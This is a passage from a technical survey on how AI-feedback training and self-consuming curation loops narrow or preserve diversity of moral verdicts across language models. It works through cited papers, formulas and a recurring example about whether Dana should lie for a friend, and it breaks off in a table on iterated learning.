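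Developers do not all draw on the same people, and differences between their users' views need not be errors. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, allow each model its own human data and measure how far apart the models remain. They describe each model's outputs by an average, such as its share of verdicts for lying, and measure diversity by the variance of these averages across models. If the links between models are symmetric, every model uses the same proportion of synthetic data, and each reproduces its training mix exactly, then once the models stop changing,

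variance between models ≤ variance between their human sources / (1 + λμ₂)²

Here λ is the amount of synthetic data per unit of human data, and μ₂ measures how well connected the network is. μ₂ is 0 if the models form groups that share nothing with each other and 1 if every model draws equally on all the models, including itself.

Suppose three developers' human data favors Dana's lie 20%, 40% and 90% of the time. Half of each model's training verdicts come from its own human data and half from a pool of all three models' outputs, so λ and μ₂ are both 1. The models settle at 35%, 45% and 70%. The range shrinks from 70 percentage points to 35 and the variance falls to a quarter of its original value, but the average stays at 50%. The models never become identical, because each keeps training on its own developer's human data.

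Each model's answers become more varied. Averaged over the three models, the chance that two answers from the same model differ rises from 33% to 46%, while the chance for two answers from the whole pool stays at 50%, so diversity between models has become diversity within each model. Someone who always asks the third model about Dana will now get the case for honesty in 30% of answers instead of 10%, which may be an improvement. This gain depends on the model giving answers in these proportions instead of always giving its most likely one.

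Groups of models that train only a little on each other's outputs can keep most of their differences. Suppose there are two pairs of models, and each model takes 90% of its synthetic data from its own pair and 10% from the other, with as much human data as synthetic. If the human data favors lying 80% of the time on average in one pair and 20% in the other, the gap between the pairs shrinks only from 60 percentage points to 50, while any gap within a pair shrinks by half. Language differences or licensing rules that keep developers' data apart could similarly make models within a market more alike while preserving differences between markets.

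Wei and colleagues tested their predictions with four image generators. One had photographs of all ten categories in a standard dataset, and the other three had only some of them, such as cats and deer. The researchers used a separate image-recognition model to measure differences between the generators' pictures. More synthetic data and denser links generally made the generators more alike, as the formula predicts, but generators that retrained only on their own data and outputs did not become more alike as the share of synthetic data grew.

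That exception is not good evidence for keeping models apart, because Wei and colleagues attribute those differences to instability in the generators rather than to meaningful specialization. Similarly, models that had each deteriorated in isolation might reach different moral verdicts about Dana only because they had become erratic. Researchers could check for this by reordering the answer options, which should not change a considered verdict.

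## Training on an AI judge's preferences

A model that acts as the judge in AI feedback can shape another model's judgments without writing any of the text that the other model learns from. If the judge slightly favors one side of a moral question, the trained model can end up taking that side almost every time.

### From written principles to a trained model

The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic. In the first phase, a model answered questions, criticized its own answers using a list of written principles, called the constitution, and revised them. The researchers then trained the original model on the revisions. The second phase introduced AI feedback. In Dana's case it would work like this:

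1. The model writes two replies to Dana, A in favor of lying and B against it.
2. A judging model reads both replies and picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution.
3. The developer trains a reward model on many such choices. It gives every reply a score, and the gap between two scores reflects how often the judge prefers one to the other.
4. The developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the original model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving far from where it started.

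Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the principle is drawn at random for each comparison. One principle might favor loyalty to the friend and another honesty, so the judge can choose differently across comparisons even if it applies each principle consistently.

Price is a large part of the appeal of AI judges. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while a model's preferences have less noise but more bias. On moral questions, some of the noise in human preferences comes from disagreement between people.

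Anthropic's documents show that it still uses the method. Its January 2026 announcement describes Claude ranking possible responses and calls the constitution the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. According to the notice for an interview in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), the constitution has grown from a list of principles into a 20,000-word document used in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists data generated by other models among the training sources and says that later training aimed at the constitution's values. It also says that paid workers help improve the company's models by selecting preferences. None of these documents shows how widely Anthropic uses the method or gives the shares of human and AI judgments.

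Lambert describes Nvidia's use of both human preferences and model feedback, and reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. AI feedback has also spread to rubrics, in which a model writes a checklist for each question and a judge scores answers against it. A rubric for Dana's question could give points for "protects the friend's job", and so determine which answer is favored before any judge reads a reply.

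### Where disagreement disappears

Some disagreement can disappear when the developer records the judge's choices. Suppose the judge would prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons. If the developer asks many times and keeps only the more common choice, the training data will contain only a preference for A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many prominent systems reduce split judgments to a majority vote in this way and treat the minority choices as noise.

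Even if the developer keeps every choice, the reward model must turn them into one score per reply. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

chance that the judge prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. With only two replies, this loses nothing, since a score gap of 0.405 stands for 60%. With three or more, Halpern and colleagues show that under ideal conditions the scores rank replies by their Borda score, which is the chance of beating a randomly chosen rival.

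Suppose that in 55% of judgments, lying ranks first, refusing to discuss the matter second and telling the truth last. In the other 45%, refusing ranks first, telling the truth second and lying last. Lying beats each alternative 55% of the time. Refusing beats lying 45% of the time and telling the truth every time, an average of 72.5%. Refusing therefore gets the highest score, even though lying ranks above it in most judgments. The method favors replies that rarely rank last, which can be bland.

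The result also depends on which replies the model happened to write. If the comparison includes ten paraphrases of the reply in favor of lying instead of one, lying scores 50.9% and refusing 50%, so lying wins even though no judgment has changed.

The largest loss can come in the last step. Reinforcement learning looks for the mix of replies that maximizes

expected reward − τ × KL(new model, starting model)

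where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ sets the penalty for departing from the starting model. With two replies, let x be the new model's share of A and x₀ the starting model's share. At the maximum, a small increase in x gains as much reward as it costs in penalty:

r_A − r_B = τ [ln(x/(1 − x)) − ln(x₀/(1 − x₀))]

Rearranging gives the odds of A over B:

new odds = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/τ)

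If the reward model has learned the judge's 60% preference exactly, exp(r_A − r_B) is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The formula therefore raises the judge's odds to the power 1/τ. When the starting model is evenly split and τ is 1, the new odds are 1.5 and the model recommends lying 60% of the time. When τ is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model recommends lying 98% of the time.

| Judge prefers A | Model gives A, τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
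|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of τ between 0.01 and 0.1. The same formula holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model.

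Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse", but they trace it to the starting model. If that model gives A only 10% of the time, then with τ at 1 and a judge who prefers A 60% of the time, the trained model gives A just 14% of the time. In this case, the judge's preferred view nearly disappears. Both explanations follow from the same formula, because a large τ preserves the starting model's bias while a small τ exaggerates the judge's bias.

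Xiao and colleagues found very lopsided starting odds in two real models, but they compared pairs of complete texts. A long reply is almost always less probable than a short one, whatever it recommends. One reply telling Dana to lie could be a million times more probable than another giving the same advice, so these measurements don't show that the models' moral verdicts were equally lopsided.

The formula also shows when AI feedback makes different models alike. Suppose one model starts by recommending the lie 30% of the time and another 70%. With the same 60% judge and τ at 0.1, they end at 96% and 99%, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 3. But if two developers start with evenly split models and use different judges, one preferring the lie 60% of the time and the other 40%, their models end at 98% and 2%. Each model loses nearly all its variety, but the gap between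 them grows from 0 to 96 points. A shared judge therefore threatens diversity between models much more than AI feedback itself does.

These figures describe training that runs to its theoretical end. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the model closer to where it started. Sharpening is also sometimes desirable. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in one widely used set of human preferences, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. Ignoring a minority label improves the model when that label is a mistake.

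### Keeping the minority answer

Slocum and colleagues' correction splits the penalty in two. One part, with weight τ, still keeps the model near its starting point. The other, with weight α, rewards it for varied answers. The formula becomes

new odds = (starting odds)^(τ/α) × (judge's odds)^(1/α)

Setting α equal to τ gives the standard method. With α at 1 and τ at 0.1, a model that initially chooses A 10% of the time and learns from a judge that prefers A 60% of the time ends up choosing A 55% of the time, compared with 87% under the standard method. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using different values for α and τ made stories about a doctor more varied in names and family relationships, while raising the temperature of a standard model produced strings of non-words. The researchers found that fully proportional answers were somewhat lower in quality, and that a setting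 between the two extremes worked best.

Xiao and colleagues remove the starting model from the target, so that the new odds equal the judge's odds. Their first version made one small model write gibberish, because most strings of words are meaningless and the reward model had never learned to score them. A revised version applies the new rule only to replies that are reasonably likely under the starting model. This version reduced the mismatch between model and reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

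Other researchers keep several reward models instead of one. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes a method for learning a collection of reward models in which the share that score one reply above another matches the share of human raters who prefer it. The method doesn't require information about which group each rater belongs to. Training a separate reward model for every person would be far too expensive, so *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to represent many people's rankings fairly with only a few rankings.

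All these corrections require labels that preserve disagreement. If an AI judge picks A every time, a method that faithfully reproduces its preferences will also produce A every time, and raising α can't recover the views of people who were never asked.

### What happens in trained models

Released models show the loss of variety that the formula predicts, at least outside morality. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) had ten open models associate colors with words such as "chalk" and rate similarity among animals and among politicians. They simulated a population from each model by varying its prompts and temperature, then measured whether the simulated individuals differed from one another or just gave erratic answers.

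No model came close to human diversity overall. Models trained on human or AI preferences were generally less diverse than versions without that training, although Gemma models were an exception in one test. This fits preference collapse, but the researchers compared finished models, so other differences in training may have contributed. We also can't learn much about Dana from color associations, because a person who links "obligation" with gray instead of brown has no reasons to defend.

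*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) suggests that preference training may matter less than the formula implies. The researchers repeatedly asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions during training, on moral and political topics such as abortion and immigration, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. The models' stances changed most during supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate example answers, and often within the first tenth of it. On immigration, training a Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, while training the same model instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

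Preference training came next and usually changed much less. The researchers used UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI preferences, and found that the preferred and rejected replies in such datasets tend to express nearly the same values. If both replies tell Dana to lie and the judge picks the clearer one, the model learns to be clear. When the researchers built a dataset whose paired replies differed in values, preference training could change the model's stance, and the size of the change depended on the algorithm.

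Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from UltraFeedback as minimal, which seems to understate them. With one algorithm, support for action on climate change rose by 0.27, more than the shift Alpaca caused on immigration. Still, the study shows that a judge can only choose among the views it is offered. The example answers in WildChat and Alpaca also came from older models, so a developer who worries about inheriting another model's values should check those answers at least as carefully as the judge.

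A model's behavior also depends on whose ratings it is trained on. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, published at the AAAI 2026 conference, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. People who rated the same reply disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then trained seven models on ratings from different groups. On measures of toxicity and emotional awareness, models trained on liberal participants' ratings improved by 5.0 percentage points relative to those trained on conservative participants' ratings. The difference was 4.7 points for White relative to Black participants and 3.4 points for female relative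 to male participants.

Technical choices had larger effects. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. DPO did better than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt. Training on every rating may have worked better partly because it used more labels, since each reply had about three raters and a majority vote leaves only one label. The study mainly measured toxicity, so it can't show whether the models' opinions became more varied.

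Human raters within each group agreed only modestly about toxicity, with reliability scores between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A single AI judge chosen to represent a group, such as a model told to judge as a conservative, would replace that disagreement with one view.

### Rewarding better arguments

Perhaps a judge could avoid favoring one side by rewarding the quality of an argument instead of its conclusion. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma 4 model. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that nobody could fulfill both of the conflicting duties in each one. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers from each of five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. It then compared every pair of its own answers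 in both orders, and the researchers rewarded the answers that won. If the winner changed with the order, they counted a tie.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect answers to people seeking advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever side narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
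| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive but no better at judging. Its answers used "must" and "should" more often and contained fewer concessions such as "though" and "even if". Dana's answer might lose the concession "unless your friend's job puts others at risk", which is the part that matters if the friend drives a school bus.

The judge could often recognize good arguments. Before training, it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time on pairs of human-written arguments where it gave the same answer in both orders. Its accuracy hardly changed on pairs that it could decide both before and after training. The problem is that a reward for arguing well doesn't penalize wrong conclusions, which people can also argue for well.

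The model's style changed in similar ways under all five perspectives, so it did not adopt one ethical doctrine. Fewer of its verdicts depended on order, but this was not a loss of moral diversity, because the order-dependent changes were noise. The study did not measure how often the model's verdicts vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. It does show that a model can become more consistent, which could easily be mistaken for better judgment, while its judgment gets slightly worse.

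### Why a model can learn from its own preferences

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes the latent value hypothesis to explain how reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) can improve a model by training it on its own judgments, which give it no new information. According to the hypothesis, a model learns a great deal about human values from internet text, but predicting the next word makes little use of that knowledge. When the model is prompted with a constitution to judge which of two replies is less harmful, it draws on the knowledge, and training on those judgments makes the model use it when it writes.

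Young represents each reply as a point in space and values as directions in it. A model tends to write replies that lie far along its writing direction w, and the judge prefers replies that lie far along its own direction v. Training changes the writing direction to

w + v/τ

In Young's two-dimensional example, true safety lies along the first axis. The model starts with w = (0.1, 0.995), which is almost unrelated to safety, and the constitution produces v = (0.95, 0.31). With τ at 1, w + v is (1.05, 1.305). Scaling this back to a length of 1 gives a safety component of 0.63, up from 0.1. A bad constitution that produces v = (−0.8, 0.6) would instead lower the safety component to −0.40, so the model would favor unsafe replies.

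Training on the good constitution also adds its second component, 0.31, which has nothing to do with safety. If that axis represented loyalty over honesty, a developer who asked only for safer replies would also push the model towards telling Dana to lie. With τ at 0.1, the new direction, scaled to a length of 1, is (0.92, 0.39), which is close to the judge's own. The model then has most of the judge's preferences, including some that are not in the constitution. Young warns that even a harmless-sounding instruction such as "not being preachy" could produce a harmful direction without anyone noticing.

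The hypothesis also implies that AI feedback is limited, because a constitution can't draw out what the model never learned. Young expects AI feedback to fail on new dilemmas, culture-specific norms, and values that have changed since the training text was written, and recommends human feedback for these. A community that rarely appears in that text may therefore have little influence on the judge, even if the constitution is carefully written to require fairness.

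Young offers no new experiments. The hypothesis fits an earlier finding that larger models make better judges, but so does almost any theory in which larger models are more capable. The hypothesis also assumes one true direction for values, in which further is always better, but a friend can be too loyal or not loyal enough. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' result is compatible with the hypothesis if the direction for "argues well" differs from the direction for "judges well", but they did not look for either direction inside the model.

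If the trained model becomes the next judge, Young expects repeated training to level off as long as the constitution keeps producing the same direction, but the direction could drift. Even one round can make a model disagree with most people. Suppose 60% of people think Dana should tell the truth, while the judge prefers the lie 60% of the time. With τ at 0.1, a model that starts evenly split would recommend the lie 98% of the time after training. Proportional training would reduce this to 60%, which is still the opposite of the human majority's view.

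Adding some human labels to the pool hardly helps. If a tenth of the labels come from people, the pooled preference for lying falls from 60% to 58%, and the model still recommends the lie 96% of the time. The human labels would be more useful if the developer kept them separate and compared them with the judge's choices, because the comparison would show that the judge and the people disagree.

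## Repeated selection by one judge or by several

A developer can use a judge's choices without training a reward model. The model writes several candidate replies, the judge picks one, and the developer trains the next model on many such picks. The cycle then repeats with the new model. Researchers call the picking step curation. The judge can be another model or the public, since people repost the replies they like and a crawler may later collect them.

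### One judge, many rounds

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this loop leads if the judge's preferences never change. The judge gives each reply x a reward r(x) and picks among the candidates with probabilities proportional to e^r(x). With very many candidates,

next share of x = current share of x × e^r(x) / Z

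where Z is the average of e^r over the model's current replies. With two verdicts, each round therefore multiplies the odds of one over the other by e raised to the difference in reward.

Suppose 60% of a model's replies tell Dana to lie, and the judge gives those replies a reward advantage of 0.5. The odds that a reply recommends lying start at 1.5 to 1 and grow by a factor of 1.65 each round. After five rounds they are about 18 to 1, so 95% of replies recommend the lie.

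| Round | Share for lying, starting at 60% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 15% |
| 3 | 87% | 33% |
| 5 | 95% | 58% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 94% |

The last column shows that this loop amplifies the judge's view, whether or not it was the majority view to begin with.

Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of this process have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning with a penalty of τ = 1/t for departing from the starting model. Ten rounds of mild selection therefore sharpen a preference as much as one run with τ = 0.1, although nobody chose a small penalty.

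Smaller sets of candidates slow the process but don't change the end result. If the judge chooses between only two replies at a time, the 60% share reaches 85% after five rounds instead of 95%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises to the highest level available at the start and that the variance of the reward falls to zero. Only replies tied for the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to each other as before. Replies can therefore still vary in ways that don't affect the reward, such as how they word the advice to lie.

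They tested this on a generator of small photographs in ten classes, with an image classifier as the judge. In each round the generator made 50,000 pictures and the researchers kept 2,500. When the judge rewarded pictures that looked like airplanes, airplanes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. Another judge rewarded any picture that the classifier was confident about, whatever its class. The classes' shares still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier's confidence depends partly on the class. Similarly, a judge that rewards clear advice could shift replies to Dana's question toward lying if replies in favor of lying tend to be clearer.

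Human data limits the takeover. When two thirds of the training pictures were real, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward still rose. In Dana's case, suppose each round's training data includes human verdicts that favor lying 60% of the time. The share of the model's verdicts that favor lying settles at 65% if human verdicts make up two thirds of the data, and at 91% if they make up a tenth.

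### A judge that changes with the model

The public's preferences may shift as people get used to what a model writes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the loop by moving the judge's preference slightly towards the model's average output after every round. A fixed judge's favorite wins wherever the model starts, but when the judge adapts, any option can win if it has a large enough head start in both the model's output and the judge's preference. An early error could then become permanent because the judge would come to prefer it.

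In the main experiment, a judge that initially preferred airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and one that initially preferred cats produced mostly cats. The judge's preference moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so a fixed judge would have given nearly the same result. The experiment therefore confirms that selection has a strong effect, but it hardly tests what the judge's drift adds.

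The researchers tested including real data in each training batch as a remedy. When 90% of each batch was real, the classes stayed nearly equal whichever class the judge preferred at first. With 50% real data spread evenly over the classes, four classes that the researchers wanted to protect fell to between 6% and 8% of the output. With only 33% real data, chosen to protect those four classes, those classes stayed between 8% and 11%. A developer who wants to keep a minority moral view may therefore do better by collecting more examples of that view than more human text in general.

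### Two judges and a lottery

Until recently, fresh human data looked like the only protection against this kind of collapse. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that judges who disagree can also prevent it. For each pick, a lottery chooses which judge decides: judge 1 with probability q and judge 2 with probability 1 − q. With very many candidates, the update becomes

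next share of x = current share of x × [q e^r₁(x) / Z₁ + (1 − q) e^r₂(x) / Z₂]

where r₁ and r₂ are the two judges' rewards and Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂ over the model's current replies.

The analysis behind this result assumes that the judges' favorite replies don't overlap and that the starting model already produces some of each judge's favorites. It also assumes that each judge rates the other's favorites clearly lower than its own, that every other kind of reply loses share in every round, and that each new model reproduces the picks exactly.

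Under these conditions, the replies that neither judge favors disappear, and the model settles into a mixture of the two sets of favorites. The exact split depends on leakage, which is how often a judge picks the other judge's favorites. If Δ₁ is the gap in judge 1's rewards between the two sets, and all replies within a set have the same reward, then judge 1's leakage factor is κ₁ = e^−Δ₁, and likewise for judge 2. The long-run share of judge 1's favorites lies between

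(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂)

provided that q is larger than κ₁ and smaller than 1 − κ₂. If 70% of the judging favors lying and both leakage factors are 0.1, the share ends up between 67% and 78%. As the gaps grow, the range closes in on 70%.

Falahati and colleagues interpret this limit as a bargain. In a Nash bargain, named after the mathematician John Nash, each party compares an agreement with what it would get if the talks failed. Here, failure means that the model gives only the other judge's favorites. If a share α of replies goes to judge 1's favorites, judge 1's gain is proportional to α and judge 2's to 1 − α. The weighted Nash solution maximizes

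α^q × (1 − α)^(1−q)

and the maximum is at α = q, exactly the split that the loop approaches when leakage vanishes.

The mathematics doesn't guarantee an outcome as fair as this suggests. The lottery's probabilities also serve as the parties' bargaining power, so whoever sets q decides the bargain. The calculation considers only mixtures of the two favorites, which leaves out any compromise that both judges might accept.

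### What happened in the experiments

Falahati and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment for 25 rounds with two judges, each preferring a different class. The table gives the entropy of the classes the generator produced. For comparison, the last column gives the entropy of a generator that made only the two favorite classes, in the lottery's proportions.

| Picks made by the less-used judge | Entropy of the pictures (bits) | Two classes in the lottery's proportions |
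|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 40% | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 1.58 | 1.00 |

Two judges with equal shares preserved much more variety than one, and five judges raised the entropy to 2.43 bits, out of a possible 3.32. But a judge that made 30% of the picks preserved almost no variety, although the theory for strong preferences predicts that its favorite class should make up about 30% of the pictures. Lotteries that gave the judges equal or nearly equal shares preserved variety, while the others came close to ordinary collapse.

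The closest experiment to language-model training used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 replies, and the researchers retrained it on those picked by a helpfulness judge, a safety judge or an equal mixture of both. Selection by a single judge improved that judge's score at the expense of the other's, while the mixture kept both scores competitive. With the mixture, about 60% of word pairs in the replies were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% with a single judge.

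That is a gain in variety of wording, and replies can differ in wording but give the same verdict. Helpfulness and safety are also not opposing sides of a moral question, since one reply to Dana can be both helpful and safe. None of these experiments tested judges that disagree about what a person should do.

### Weak preferences still favor the majority

A stable mixture can be very lopsided. The following worked illustration, which is not in the paper, applies the large-pool update to two verdicts. Judge 1 favors lying and judge 2 favors telling the truth, and each gives its favorite a weight of E against 1 for the other. If a is the share of replies for lying, then Z₁ = aE + 1 − a and Z₂ = a + (1 − a)E. The mixture is stable when neither verdict gains or loses share:

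qE/Z₁ + (1 − q)/Z₂ = 1

q/Z₁ + (1 − q)E/Z₂ = 1

Solving these gives q/Z₁ = 1/(E + 1), and therefore

a = (q(E + 1) − 1)/(E − 1)

with a capped at 0 and 1. The table assumes that 70% of the judging favors lying.

| Weight on favorite (E) | How often a judge picks its favorite from a pair | Long-run share for lying | Judging share the minority side needs to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 74% | over 9% |
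| 3 | 75% | 90% | over 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% | over 33% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 100% | over 40% |

With weak preferences, each judge often picks the other's favorite, and the more common verdict benefits more from this. Honesty therefore disappears when E is 2, even though the judge that favors it makes 30% of the picks. The model amplifies the majority preference among the judges, whichever verdict the model started with. Falahati and colleagues' simulations show the same effect on a much smaller scale, because their judges had strong preferences. When one judge made 90% of the picks, its favorites ended up with a 91.0% share, which is what the formula gives for an E of about 80.

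The long-run share of replies that recommend lying also depends on the number of candidates. With E = 10 and 70% of the judging in favor of lying, it is 74% with a very large pool, 78% with ten candidates, 99% with four and 100% with two. The judge who favors honesty can't pick an honest reply if both candidates in a pair recommend lying, and this happens more often as honest replies become rarer. Pairs are the standard format in AI feedback, so a lottery that works with large pools could fail in that setting. Small pools might also explain why a 70–30 lottery left so little variety in the photographs, although the theory's other simplifications could be responsible.

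Judges whose preferences differ in strength cause another problem. Suppose each judge makes half the picks, but the one that favors lying weights it 10 to 1, while the one that favors honesty weights it only 2 to 1. After repeated selection, lying makes up 94% of the replies. A judge that gives substantial weight to both answers thus has less influence than one that gives nearly all its weight to one, even though both make the same number of picks.

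A compromise can also displace both favorites. Suppose the two judges are equally strong, with E = 10, and some replies suggest that Dana ask the friend to call the manager. If both judges give this advice a weight of 6, it gains share in every round until no other advice is left, because 6 is above 5.5, the average of 10 and 1. At a weight of 5, it disappears. The paper's assumptions exclude this case by requiring that everything except the favorites loses share. The compromise might be good advice for Dana, but the two judges would not have preserved two views.

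### Judges that filter one after the other

The same group had earlier studied judges who filter in sequence. In *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), a developer picks the outputs to train the model on, and the public then chooses which of the released model's outputs to keep and share. If the developer and the public share any favorites, only those survive. Suppose the developer's equal favorites are protecting the friend and refusing to discuss the matter, and the public's are giving honest advice and refusing. The model would end up refusing.

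If the developer and the public have no favorites in common, the developer's favorites survive and the public can only choose among them. This advantage depends on the developer training on its own picks. If every reply had to pass both judges' filters before training, their weights would multiply and their order wouldn't matter. If one judge favored lying 3 to 1 and the other favored honesty 2 to 1, the odds of lying would grow by half each round, and an even split would become 98% to 2% after ten rounds.

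The paper also proves that a process of this kind can't simultaneously preserve each side's separate favorites, give both sides equal influence and reach a result that doesn't depend on its starting point. It states this for any repeated selection with the same choice rule, which seems too broad, because an equal lottery between two equally strong judges, each with a single favorite, meets all three conditions if the pool is large. The method a developer uses to combine the judges therefore matters as much as the number of judges.

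### Judging by an incomplete reference

Some judges only compare outputs with a set of trusted examples. This is a common way to filter out poor synthetic data, but if the examples cover only part of what people write, the filter treats rare but valid content as an error. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in institutions such as hospitals, which each have only their own records to compare with.

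They prove, for bell-curve data, that variety then falls towards zero even if the developer keeps all the old data, including the original human data. Without selection, the batch in round t adds only about 1/t² to the error variance, so the total stays limited. With selection, each new batch shifts the pool in the same direction by about 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

Keeping the old verdicts in the pool slows the loss of dissent but doesn't stop it. In Dana's case, suppose 10% of the original verdicts dissent, and each round adds a batch as large as the original set, picked by a judge who weights the majority verdict 3 to 1. Dissent falls to about 2% of the pool after ten rounds and 0.5% after a hundred.

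Qiao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with several other kinds of data. When they kept the data from every round, the spread after 200 rounds was 95% to 104% of the original without selection and below 15% with it. Generating five times as much data per round did not help. In a test with the language model Llama-2-7B on news articles, a filter that compared outputs only with technology articles led to worse results on other topics than random selection did.

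Their remedy is to build a shared reference from several institutions' data without exchanging the raw records. They tested it with ten parties that held different, unbalanced sets of photographs. The generator's score for covering the variety in the real photographs was 0.48 with random selection, 0.35 when the filter kept pictures closest to the average of the real ones, and 0.57 and 0.58 with two versions of the shared reference. Qiao and colleagues warn that if most of the participants are biased, the shared reference will enforce their bias. A shared reference built from moral examples from ten forums with similar users would have this problem.

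### Whether different companies' judges count as different preferences

A developer who wants several preferences might use judges from several companies. Falahati and colleagues found some evidence for this when they also tested three picture-scoring models from different makers. Using one model gave a score of 60 to 72 on a standard measure of distance from real pictures, where lower is better. Using two gave 52 to 58, and using all three gave about 44. But each judge mainly preserved variety in what it scored. When a pair left out the model that scores beauty, the variation in beauty scores fell to about the level under a single judge.

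The theory depends on how far apart the judges' favorites are, regardless of who made the judges. When the two favorites moved closer together in simulations, a single compromise replaced the mixture, and when they coincided there was no variety to preserve. If three companies' judges prefer lying in 60%, 70% and 80% of comparisons, picking among them at random leads to a model that always recommends lying. One company's model could provide more disagreement than those three judges if it judged by a different principle each time and the principles changed its choices.

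Drawing judges equally from all available companies also makes q depend on which companies are in the market. If seven of ten judges favor lying, those seven do 70% of the judging, even if most people favor honesty. Adding an eleventh judge that agrees with the seven would make the imbalance worse while appearing to make the panel more diverse.

Developers can check for these problems before they start a loop. They can have every judge score the same replies, which would show whether the judges have different favorites and how strong their preferences are. With a large pool and equally strong judges, they can then choose the lottery that produces a given share a:

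q = (a(E − 1) + 1)/(E + 1)

If a survey found that 60% of people favored lying, judges with E = 3 would need q = 0.55, and judges with E = 1.5 would need q = 0.52. In the second case, a developer who set q to the survey's 60% would get a model that always recommends lying. When judges' preferences are this weak, small errors in measuring them make a large difference, so it would be safer to also keep some human verdicts in every round's training data.

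## Fine-tuning successive models on their predecessors' views

A judge can steer a loop by choosing which answers the next model learns from. Suppose instead that a developer trains each new model on whatever its predecessor wrote about Dana, without selecting answers. Random copying errors favor neither side, but each new model also has its own assumptions. A theory that predates language models predicts that these assumptions will eventually replace the views learned from the first model.

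### How a chain forgets its first teacher

Iterated learning theory describes a series of learners in which each one learns from the output of the one before. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used such chains in 1932 to expose hidden biases in people, as Chazelle and Wang (2016) recount in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish showed that a chain of learners who follow Bayes' rule converges to the learners' prior, according to *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). The prior is the set of probabilities that learners assign to the possibilities before they see any data.

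Suppose each model has either a lying habit, which means it tells people in Dana's position to lie 80% of the time, or an honest habit, which means it does so 20% of the time. Every new model starts by giving the lying habit a probability of 60%. It reads some of its predecessor's verdicts, updates that probability, adopts the lying habit with the updated probability, and writes verdicts for its successor. Whichever habit the first model had, the chance that a model has the lying habit approaches 60% over many successive models.

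| Verdicts passed to each new model | Chance that a model switches from its predecessor's honest habit to the lying one | Generations until the first model's influence halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | less than 1 |
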